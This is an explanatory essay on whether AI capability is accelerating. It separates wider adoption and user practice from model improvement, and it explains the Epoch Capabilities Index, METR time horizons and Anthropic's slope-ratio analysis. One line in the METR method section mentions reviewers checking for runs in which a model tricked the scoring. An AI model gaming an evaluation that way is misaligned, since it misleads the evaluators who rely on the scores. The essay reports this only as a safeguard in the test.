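# Is AI Capability Accelerating in Real Work? Telling Better Models Apart from Wider and More Skilled Use

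## How better models, wider use and practice each raise output

Generative AI systems, which write text, computer code and other material on request, have spread quickly through offices since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many of the people and firms that use them report fast-rising output. Output may be rising because the models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, are improving at an ever faster rate. But it also rises when more people use an unchanged model, when users get better at using it, or when a firm starts to count something else as output. Economists faced a similar problem with seed corn and electric motors long before they studied AI.

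### From a model to measured output

Capability is what a model can do on given tasks, regardless of who uses it or how widely. Researchers mostly measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks that involve no worker. Whether a capable model raises a firm's recorded output depends on several other things, each of which can change while the model stays the same.

Adoption is when a person or firm starts using AI, and the adoption rate is the share who use it. Diffusion is the spread of adoption, and of heavier use, through a firm, an industry or an economy. A good model does not guarantee either. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines who uses Codex, an OpenAI tool for agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf). In June 2026, fewer than 1 percent of active individual users of ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the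 previous 28 days, compared with 17.3 percent in outside organisations and almost everyone at OpenAI. If capability alone drove adoption, the three rates should be much closer. The researchers attribute the differences to factors such as access to the right files, managers' expectations, and whether anyone is in place to review the results.

Firms with the same adoption rate may differ greatly in intensity, meaning how much each user relies on AI. In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the 10% of firms that use AI most generated 8.3 times as many output tokens (the small units of text a model writes) per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January 2026. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which draws on data from ChatGPT's business version, describes firms as still learning where AI belongs in their work and warns against assuming that fast adoption has already raised productivity.

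User skill matters as well. Anthropic (2026) examined a week of Claude conversations from February 2026 and found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier got a successful result about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when comparing people within the same narrow task, and 4 after adding controls for model, type of use and country. Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded. The gap may come from a learning effect, the gain from practice while the model stays the same. It may also arise because early users differed from later ones and because disappointed users left. Separating the effect of practice from that of model upgrades in the same months requires data that follow the same people over time.

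Output also depends on which tasks people use AI for. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) linked AI use to detailed job tasks in a national survey of American workers. Measures of how exposed a job is to AI explained only about half of the variation in use across workers. Some people used AI for many more tasks than others who did similar work. The mix of tasks also shifts as new users arrive. Anthropic valued the tasks in its sample by the wages of people who do them for a living, and the average fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour between November 2025 and February 2026. It fell partly because users asked more simple questions about sport or the weather, and partly because coding work moved to another Anthropic product.

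Finally, AI leaves some steps as slow as before. Suppose it lets an analyst do 40 percent of her work three times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 73.3 (60 plus 13.3), so her output per hour is 1.36 times what it was. Even a model that finished the 40 percent instantly would raise her output per hour to only 1.67 times the original level.

Data from real software work show the same pattern, with AI tools raising the amount of code written more than the amount of work finished. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers and estimated that the full set of AI coding tools raised commits (saved changes to code) by 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that coding agents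 raised pull requests (proposed code changes) by 23 percent, but reviewing the extra code had become the bottleneck, and the rise in completed pieces of work was too small to distinguish from zero.

Measured output can fall at first. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas describes a "J-curve", in which firms divert effort to reorganising and learning, which output statistics don't record, and the gains show up later.

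### The output formula

Uplift is output with AI divided by output without it, for the same person at the same time. An uplift of 1.5, or 1.5x, means half as much again. Set the output of a worker without AI at 1, let *a* be the share of workers who use AI, and let *u* be their average uplift. The users produce *u* each and the others produce 1 each, so average output per worker is

*a* × *u* + (1 − *a*) × 1 = 1 + *a*(*u* − 1).

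The number *u* combines most of the chain, since it depends on the model, the user's skill and the task mix, including how much of the job AI is used for. The formula assumes that users would have been average workers without AI, and that their use of it doesn't affect anyone else's output. Either assumption can be wrong. If the most productive people adopt AI first, for example, simply comparing users with non-users overstates *u*.

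Economists already reason this way. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) found that workers who used generative AI saved 5.4 percent of their hours, an uplift of about 1.057. According to the St. Louis Fed, which published the study, 21.8 percent of all workers had used it in the previous week. With these figures, the formula gives a gain of about 1.2 percent across the workforce, close to the 1.1 percent the study reports.

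Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* bases its estimate on work hours rather than people. The share of American work hours that involved generative AI rose by 1.6 percentage points between late 2024 and mid-2025. Multiplying that rise by gains of 15 to 30 percent, the range the article gives for real workplaces, yields roughly its estimate of 0.25 to 0.5 points of extra productivity growth. The article calls this estimate almost certainly too generous, since it assumes that workers put all the saved time to good use.

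More recent survey figures make it possible to look at the terms one by one. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* covers the period from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026:

| Share, in percent | Q3 2024 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employed adults who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2 | 39.2 |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1 | 6.3 |
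| Work hours saved | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Hours saved rose by 38 percent and the adoption rate by 39 percent, so wider use alone could account for the whole increase. The saving per assisted hour fell from about 0.39 hours to 0.35 over nearly two years in which models improved a great deal. The national figures therefore give no direct evidence of a gain from better models, but they don't rule one out. Workers estimated their own savings, and the question they answered did not cover work that nobody would have attempted without AI. The average also mixes long-standing users with newcomers, so if newcomers save less, it can fall even while every long-standing user saves more.

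### Two stories with the same total

An imaginary industry could develop in two ways over five periods. In story A, each user's uplift stays at 1.5 while the adoption rate rises from 5 to 73 percent. In story B, half the workers use AI from the start, and their uplift rises from 1.05 to 1.73.

| Period | Story A: adoption | Story A: uplift | Story B: adoption | Story B: uplift | Average output (both) | Growth (both) |
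|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.5 | 50% | 1.05 | 1.025 | |
| 2 | 12% | 1.5 | 50% | 1.12 | 1.06 | 3.4% |
| 3 | 27% | 1.5 | 50% | 1.27 | 1.135 | 7.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 1.5 | 50% | 1.50 | 1.25 | 10.1% |
| 5 | 73% | 1.5 | 50% | 1.73 | 1.365 | 9.2% |

In period 3, for example, output is 1 + 0.27 × 0.5 in story A and 1 + 0.5 × 0.27 in story B, and both equal 1.135. The two columns of inputs differ, but the output column is the same for both stories, so someone who sees only total output cannot tell which story happened.

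No model improves in story A, yet growth in the series rises from 3.4 to 7.1 to 10.1 percent before slipping to 9.2. An observer in period 4 would see only the three rising rates and might well conclude that AI was improving faster and faster.

Adoption data would show which of the two stories is true, but would not fully explain why output rose. In Story B, uplift could have risen because of better models, two years of practice with one model, or a habit of giving AI the jobs it does well. In real industries, adoption and uplift also change at the same time. If adoption rises from 20 to 40 percent while uplift rises from 1.2 to 1.4, average output rises from 1.04 to 1.16, a gain of 0.12. Wider adoption alone would have added 0.04, and higher uplift alone another 0.04. The remaining 0.04 comes from the two rising together, and there is no correct way to credit it to just one of them.

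### The S-shaped adoption curve

The adoption rates in story A are rounded points on a logistic curve, the standard description of how a new technology spreads. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up, and then slows as fewer people are left to adopt. The share of users at time *t* is *K* / (1 + e^−(*c* + *bt*)), where *K* is the ceiling, *b* is the slope and *c* sets the starting date. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid seed across American farming districts and described the differences between districts with those three numbers.

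Hybrid corn comes close to a real case of wider use alone raising output. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) put the yield advantage of hybrids at about 15 to 20 percent, with little variation between areas. A slope of 1 on the adoption curve meant that an area took four years to go from 12 to 88 percent hybrid corn acreage. At a 15 percent advantage, if a district went from 10 to 90 percent hybrid acreage, its average yield would have risen from 1.015 to 1.135 times the pre-hybrid level, even if the seed had not improved. The share of corn each farmer planted with hybrid seed also mattered, because almost no farmer planted all his corn with it the first time he tried it.

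*Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004) sets out two leading explanations for why adoption so often follows an S-shaped curve. In one, people expect different benefits from a technology, and each adopts it once the benefit exceeds the cost. In the other, people learn about the technology from their neighbours, so awareness spreads like a disease. Both models produce the curve, so choosing between them is partly a matter of taste. The speed of adoption varies widely. The clothes washer took more than 40 years to go from a quarter of American households to three quarters, while the video recorder took fewer than 10. Electric motors supplied about 4 percent of the horsepower in American factories in 1898, and their share levelled off near 90 percent around 1940.

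Hall makes a point that applies well to AI: new technologies tend to improve as they spread, because users' experience feeds back into the design. Even corn breeders had to develop new hybrids for each locality. Wider use and improvement therefore usually happen together.

Agent tools at work look like the early part of such a curve. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that Codex's share of active users at outside organisations rose from just above zero in August 2025 to about 17 percent in June 2026. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's engineers switched to Codex first, and that its legal, finance and recruiting departments made Codex their main AI tool only around April 2026. Codex itself changed while its use spread, which is the mixture Hall describes.

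### Exponential growth, acceleration and takeoff

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. A quantity that goes 100, 200, 400, 800 grows by a larger amount each period, but it still doubles once per period. From here on, acceleration means a rising percentage growth rate, so the doubling time shortens, for example from twelve months to nine and then to six. Some writers call this superexponential growth. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes, exponential growth is a straight line and acceleration curves upwards.

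The popular phrase "exponential acceleration" confuses steady exponential growth with a rising growth rate. Steady exponential growth can feel as if it is accelerating because each year brings a bigger change than the year before. A 2026 post in Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing contains both ideas. It describes results on several tests of AI on real work as rising at "a better than exponential rate", which means the growth rate is increasing, but later attributes the sense of repeated shocks to "a steady doubling of capability", which means the rate is constant. Either could be right, but they lead to different predictions about the next model.

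Totals can accelerate for reasons that lie in their make-up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, added up the revenue of leading AI companies and found that it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual pace of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the sum, the growth of the sum drifted towards Anthropic's rate, and that drift needs no speed-up at either company. (Anthropic did also have an exceptional first quarter in 2026, which Todd doubted it could repeat.)

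In AI, takeoff means a sustained acceleration of capability, which people usually expect to come from AI speeding up AI research. Researchers who study how technologies spread use "take-off" to mean the point where an adoption curve turns sharply upwards. Hall puts this point at about 20 percent adoption on a logistic curve. A product can take off in this second sense without changing after launch.

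### The rival explanations

Six explanations of fast-rising output need separating. Several of them can hold in the same firm in the same month.

- Diffusion: more people use AI, or the same people use it for more of their work. Story A is the pure case.
- Learning: the model stays the same and its users get more out of it, through better instructions, better checking or a better sense of which jobs to hand over.
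- Changed counting: the measure moves further than the work does. The median member of OpenAI's legal staff generated 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many, as Johnston and colleagues report. Those figures count text that the models produced, and a lawyer's finished work is a different quantity. In Demirer and colleagues' data the full set of coding tools goes with 17.3 times as many lines of code and 1.3 times as many releases, so the choice of unit decides most of the answer.
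- Steady capability growth: models improve at a constant percentage rate. Measured output can still accelerate. If the AI part of the formula, *a*(*u* − 1), starts at 0.01 and doubles every period, average output goes 1.01, 1.02, 1.04, 1.08, 1.16, and its growth rate rises from 1.0 to 7.4 percent, simply because the fast-growing part becomes a larger share of the whole.
- Accelerating capability: models improve at a rising percentage rate, for whatever reason. This may be brief. When Anthropic's Mythos model appeared to run ahead of trend in spring 2026, Todd thought that chance, a company catching up with its rivals or one unusually large training run explained it better than a lasting change.
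- A feedback loop through AI research: AI makes its own developers more productive, they build better models sooner, and those models help them more again. This is a cause of accelerating capability, and the one that people who expect a takeoff mostly have in mind.

### Why forecasts depend on the answer

Suppose a forecaster in period 4 of the example sees growth of 10.1 percent and assumes it will continue. Average output would then reach about 2.02 five periods later. That is impossible in story A, where uplift is fixed at 1.5, so output cannot exceed 1.5 even if every worker uses AI. Growth in story A is also about to slow, to 5.5 percent in period 6 if adoption reaches 88 percent by then. In story B, half the workforce has yet to adopt AI, and the projection may be too high or too low depending on what is raising uplift.

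Professional forecasts are just as sensitive to their inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both use the same formula for AI's effect on productivity but reach very different conclusions because they put different numbers into it.

The distinction matters most for forecasts of AI itself. In spring 2026 Todd estimated that existing trends would probably lead to something like artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) in three to four years, and that an acceleration could bring it in one to two. Both estimates depend on how fast capability grows, so even a steep rise in office output is no reason to prefer the shorter one if the rise comes from diffusion.

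## Capability trends on tests that involve no workers

The simplest way to separate model capability from adoption is to test models without users. Researchers score successive models on the same fixed set of tasks. Most claims that AI capability itself is accelerating rest on two series of such scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Both series began rising faster in 2024. It is harder to tell whether their pace has changed again since then, because few tests are hard enough for the newest models.

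### What drops out and what stays in

A model's benchmark score does not depend on how widely workers use it (the adoption rate *a* in the output formula), how much practice they have, or which tasks they choose.

The scores depend on which tests are included. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who describe the ECI's method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, think their collection of tests probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. An index with more coding tests would rank Claude higher. Developers can also train models on tasks that resemble popular tests, which may raise scores more than it raises ability on other tasks.

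Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. Before the real test, METR tries each new model on a small practice set, chooses a scaffold that suits it and fixes avoidable failures. Testers who get better at this can raise scores with the same model, just as users can raise their output with practice. Tests without workers can therefore still include a learning effect, though it is probably smaller than the effect among workers.

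Part of a rise in scores may also come from models using more computing power on each question. Epoch AI's list contains entries such as "GPT-5.2 (xhigh)" and "Claude Opus 4.5 (32k thinking)", where the words in brackets give the effort setting. A model that reasons at length before it answers costs more per question than one that answers at once, and the ECI does not adjust for that cost.

In July 2026, METR introduced a measure that takes cost into account. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI agent and a human get the same improvement for the same money. The test was a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which human contributors spent about $2,500 of labour for each one-percent speed-up. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. Their estimated expenditure horizons ranged from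 $0 to $3,300, and the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sped up training by about 1 and 1.5 percent. METR regards the human cost as very uncertain, so these figures are rough, but they show that a model can look very different once its cost is counted.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Single benchmarks don't last long. Models soon score close to 100 percent, and from then on the benchmark can't separate a good model from a better one. Ho and colleagues join many benchmarks together by assuming that every score follows one equation:

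score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. This is the same S-shaped logistic curve that describes the spread of hybrid corn, with capability in place of time. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, models 0.5, 1 and 1.5 units above the difficulty score 73, 88 and 95 percent. Above 50 percent, equal steps in capability bring smaller and smaller gains in score, so a flattening score on an old test does not mean that progress has slowed. The slope reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a short range of capability, and the slope is steep.

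None of the three quantities on the right-hand side is known in advance, so the researchers estimated them from benchmark scores. They had scores for 1,324 of the 6,802 possible pairings of 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. The researchers left out models with three or fewer benchmark scores.

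The joint fit can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose one model was tested only on old benchmarks, another only on new ones, and a third on both. The third model's results show how much harder the new benchmarks are, which puts the first two models on a common scale.

The equation does not determine the scale, because its predictions stay the same if the same number is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes halved. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published ECI uses larger numbers, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

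The fit doesn't use release dates or training costs, so when the best scores rise in a nearly straight line over time, that pattern is not an artifact of the method. The scores also agree fairly well with METR's separate measurements. A fixed gain in capability goes with multiplying the time horizon by a fixed factor, and this relationship explains 85 percent of the variation in (log) time horizons. A straight line on the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon, and a steeper line to a shorter doubling time. Whether a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale is a separate question.

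One number can't fully describe a model, as the example of Claude and GeoBench shows, but the equation still explains about 81 percent of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It does worst at the frontier (the most capable models at any given time). Almost every model scores near zero on the newest benchmarks, so their difficulty estimates are uncertain and probably too high.

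### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version of the test, which has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some it relies on experts' estimates.
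2. It runs the model, inside a scaffold, six times on each task, up to a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring.
3. It fits a logistic curve that gives the chance of success for each length of task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve uses the logarithm of the human time.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. METR also reports the length at 80 percent.

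If *h* is the 50% time horizon and *t* is the time a human needs, the curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Take a model with a time horizon of two hours and a *β* of 0.7. It succeeds on 38 percent of four-hour tasks and 81 percent of fifteen-minute ones. This is the ECI equation again, with log *h* as the capability and log *t* as the difficulty, except that METR gets the difficulty from human workers instead of inferring it from the models' scores.

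A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The model succeeds on about half of its attempts at tasks of that length overall, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee would often be faster.

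*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. The table uses Epoch AI's copy of METR's figures up to November 2025. For Claude Opus 4.6, it uses the estimate that Lee (2026) discusses in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last row is METR's result from May 2026. METR measured the last two models with a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1.

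| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 min | 2 to 10 min |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 min | 12 to 41 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 31 min | 46 min to 2 h 43 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 7 min to 4 h 31 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 48 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
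| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too unlike real work for us to learn much from the results. A program scores every task, none involves working with or against other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require care with a limited resource. METR itself lists these differences, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

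The gap between METR's tasks and real work matters more for measuring acceleration if it changes over time. If a model's time horizon on real tasks is always, for example, a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks, METR's horizons are ten times too long but their growth rate is right. If developers train mainly on work that a program can check, the gap widens and the growth rate is too high as well. METR's follow-up work on other fields found similar exponential trends at very different levels, which is some evidence that the gap is stable.

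### The break in 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the ECI with data from December 2021 to December 2025. It started with 149 models and kept only those that set a new record when they came out, which left 17. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a corner:

best score = *A* + *s* × *t* + *d* × max(0, *t* − *T*)

The fitted trend consists of two straight lines that meet at a single date. Of 5,000 possible dates, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared error. The score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. Epoch AI's headline figure is a speed-up of 90 percent (its revised calculation gives 85).

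Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the fits using AIC and BIC, two standard measures that penalise added parameters and on which a lower number is better. AIC fell from 48.8 for one line to 43.6 for two, and BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0. In 2,000 random resamples of the frontier data, two lines had the lower AIC in 90 percent of cases and the lower BIC in about 80 percent. The 90 percent interval for the ratio of the slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date of the change in slope runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The data thus support a speed-up fairly well, but its size and start date are much less certain. Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smooth upward curve, so the change may have been gradual.

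Ho and colleagues had found nearly the same thing with their own version of the data: the trend line bent in April 2024 and was 1.95 times as steep afterward. When they tested the method on simulated data, it usually detected a sudden doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average when there was none. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, which then need to be checked against other evidence.

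METR's time horizons also give some evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI found that they grew about 40 percent faster after October 2024, a speed-up that would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. The pace depends a good deal on which model ends the series. The time horizon doubled every 5.0 months from o1-preview to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but every 3.9 months if the series ends with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five days later.

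The two series use different tasks, so an odd choice of benchmarks is less likely to have produced the break. But they cover many of the same models, and both would reflect a rise in computing power spent per task. Epoch AI notes that the break roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so tend to use more computing power. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the break in the ECI. The method may explain this gap, because it fits two lines that have to meet. Such lines can't show a sudden jump, so the closest fit turns upwards before it.

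A single jump in scores and a lasting change of pace look alike at first, and only the scores of later models can distinguish them. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace that began in 2024 had lasted two years without increasing further.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

In April 2026 Anthropic applied the same idea to its own models in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on how it tested the model and what risks it found. Anthropic built a private version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic fitted two lines to the scores of its own models, using only those that had set a new high for the company, each at its best effort setting.

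The slope ratio is the slope of the late line divided by the slope of the early one. A ratio of 1 means no change of pace, and 2 means scores are rising twice as fast. Anthropic placed the corner by hand at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, rather than having a computer search for it, and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. With the corner at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the corner at Claude Opus 4.6, it went from 15.7 to 67.4.

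The early slope is almost the same in both cases, so nearly all of the difference comes from the late slope. The steepest late slope is based on one new model, Mythos Preview, which came out only two months after Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had finished the same model two months later, that slope would have been about half as steep. A ratio of 4.3 is better read as a sign that Mythos Preview scored well above the trend line than as a measured rate of progress.

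Anthropic checked the result by leaving out families of benchmarks and groups of models, and by refitting the index at each past release date to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. Its biggest worry was the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for the model, which widened the error bars. (Anthropic put the jump down to human research and not to help from AI.)

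The system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, gave a clearer measure. Anthropic fitted a single line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at the old pace. Opus 4.7, released shortly afterwards, was about 1.0 point above it, within the normal error. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview and set no record, so its result doesn't settle whether progress at the frontier had sped up, but it does show that the jump had not carried over to every model Anthropic was making.

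The next models to set records gave a better test of whether Mythos Preview was a one-time step or the start of a faster pace. After a one-time step, later models should stay a few points above the old trend line, whereas a faster pace should keep widening the gap. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5 at 161.29 and Mythos Preview at 158.91, a gain of 2.4 points in two months. The old pace would have added about 2.3 points, and twice that pace about 4.7. Anthropic concluded that progress was not accelerating further. The result leans toward that conclusion, but Mythos 5's interval of 157.3 to 165.4 is too wide to rule out the faster pace.

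Results from three months later made the case somewhat stronger. Anthropic's September 2026 card reported scores of 161.98 for Claude Mythos 5.1, 160.73 for Claude Opus 5 and 159.46 for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 therefore gained 2.5 points over Mythos 5. The old pace would have produced a gain of 3 to 4 points, and twice that pace about 7. Anthropic now described Mythos Preview as a one-time event that had moved the whole line up. The score for Mythos 5 had dropped by 1.8 points between the two cards because Anthropic refits the index whenever it adds data. That drop is larger than the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, so small differences in these scores mean little.

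### The index in November 2026

The public ECI then rose above its trend. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November gave it a record score of 174, up from the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two Claude models are the same underlying model, with extra safeguards on Fable 5.2. They therefore don't count as separate evidence.

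The best model in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154, so growth of 14 points a year would have put the best score a year later at about 168. The actual score was 6 points higher, or about five months of extra progress at that rate, which is close to the size of the Mythos Preview jump on Anthropic's own scale. This estimate is rough because it depends on the starting score. Gemini 3 Pro's interval alone was about 7 points wide, and Epoch AI also refits its index.

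Two companies reached the same level within days of each other, so a lucky training run at one of them is a less likely explanation. The pace may still not have changed, because this could be another one-time step. The models of the next several months will show whether the gap grows, as later models did after Mythos Preview. But if a jump of five months' progress arrives every half-year or so, the jumps are no longer one-time events, and the overall trend is much steeper than the old one.

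### Where METR's tasks run out

METR's series provided a second check on the trend in 2024, but it cannot do so for 2026 because the models have become too good for its tasks. When METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January, it warned that the new set had few tasks that the latest models failed. In May it added an early version of Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks.

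The problem lies in the third step of the method, because finding where the chance of success crosses 50 percent requires both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* notes that the longest task in the set takes a person 30 hours and that very few take more than 16. When a model completes most of the tasks, the estimated crossing depends on only a handful of them, and a few successes or failures can move it a long way. As the table shows, this widens the intervals. The upper end was about four times the lower end for GPT-5 and about thirteen times for Claude Opus 4.6.

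An interval from 8.5 to 55 hours would hide most accelerations. It spans 2.7 doublings, which is nearly eleven months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. If the doubling time fell to three months, the time horizon after half a year would be 1.4 times what it would otherwise have been, a difference far too small for METR's test to detect at this level.

One way around the ceiling is to estimate the time horizon from other scores. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* fits a line relating Anthropic's index to METR's earlier results and extends it to the newer models. It predicts 40 hours for Mythos Preview and 19 for Opus 4.7. The first figure lies within METR's interval, but that interval is wide enough to include almost any plausible guess. The prediction also can't be used as an independent check on the index, because it is derived from the index.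 The 80% time horizon is more promising, because the same method puts it at 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview, a length for which METR still has enough tasks.

As of August 2026, the latest entry in METR's list of time horizons was Mythos Preview, and Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 were among the models still missing. METR has continued to test new models in other ways. In June it tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and Anthropic's card reports that METR could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities with them. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic.

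To assess Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, all supplied by Anthropic, along with a few tests of its own. The model did much better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 on a low-budget version of the contest to train a small language model quickly. METR took this as a sign of above-trend progress in some skills that matter for AI research, though it thought Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level on two tests that call for more judgement, one of open-ended research and one of conceptual argument. By December, METR's home page featured a piece whose title says capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure".

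## What an exponential curve of capability does and does not show

A steeper line on the ECI means faster progress only if a point stands for the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that it doesn't, because capability has no natural unit. He thinks existing measures can rank models but cannot establish how much better one is than another. If he is right, the claims "AI is improving exponentially" and "AI is accelerating" describe a particular test and the way its makers score it.

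### Order, differences and ratios

Suppose three runners set off at 10:00 and finish at 10:20, 10:22 and 10:40. Their places (first, second and third) form an ordinal scale, which gives only their order. The clock readings form an interval scale. Differences between them are meaningful, so we can say the gap between the last two runners is nine times the gap between the first two, but it makes no sense to divide 10:40 by 10:20. The running times of 20, 22 and 40 minutes form a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so we can say the last runner took twice as long as the winner.

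Saying that one model is better than another requires only an ordinal scale. Saying that models improved more this year than last year requires an interval scale, and saying that they improved exponentially requires a ratio scale, because a percentage increase is meaningless without a true zero.

A benchmark score taken only as a score is on a ratio scale, since 20 percent is twice 10 percent. Those ratios are harder to interpret when the score is used to measure an ability. Lewis compares this to a maths test, where someone who gets six out of ten questions right is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but few people would call them 50 percent better.

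### The same models on two scales

Epoch AI lists both measures for many of the same models. The last column below shows how many times the time horizon had doubled since GPT-4.

| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 5.4 min | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 19 min | 1.8 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.2 | 22 min | 2.1 |
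| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 39 min | 2.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 91 min | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 137 min | 4.7 |

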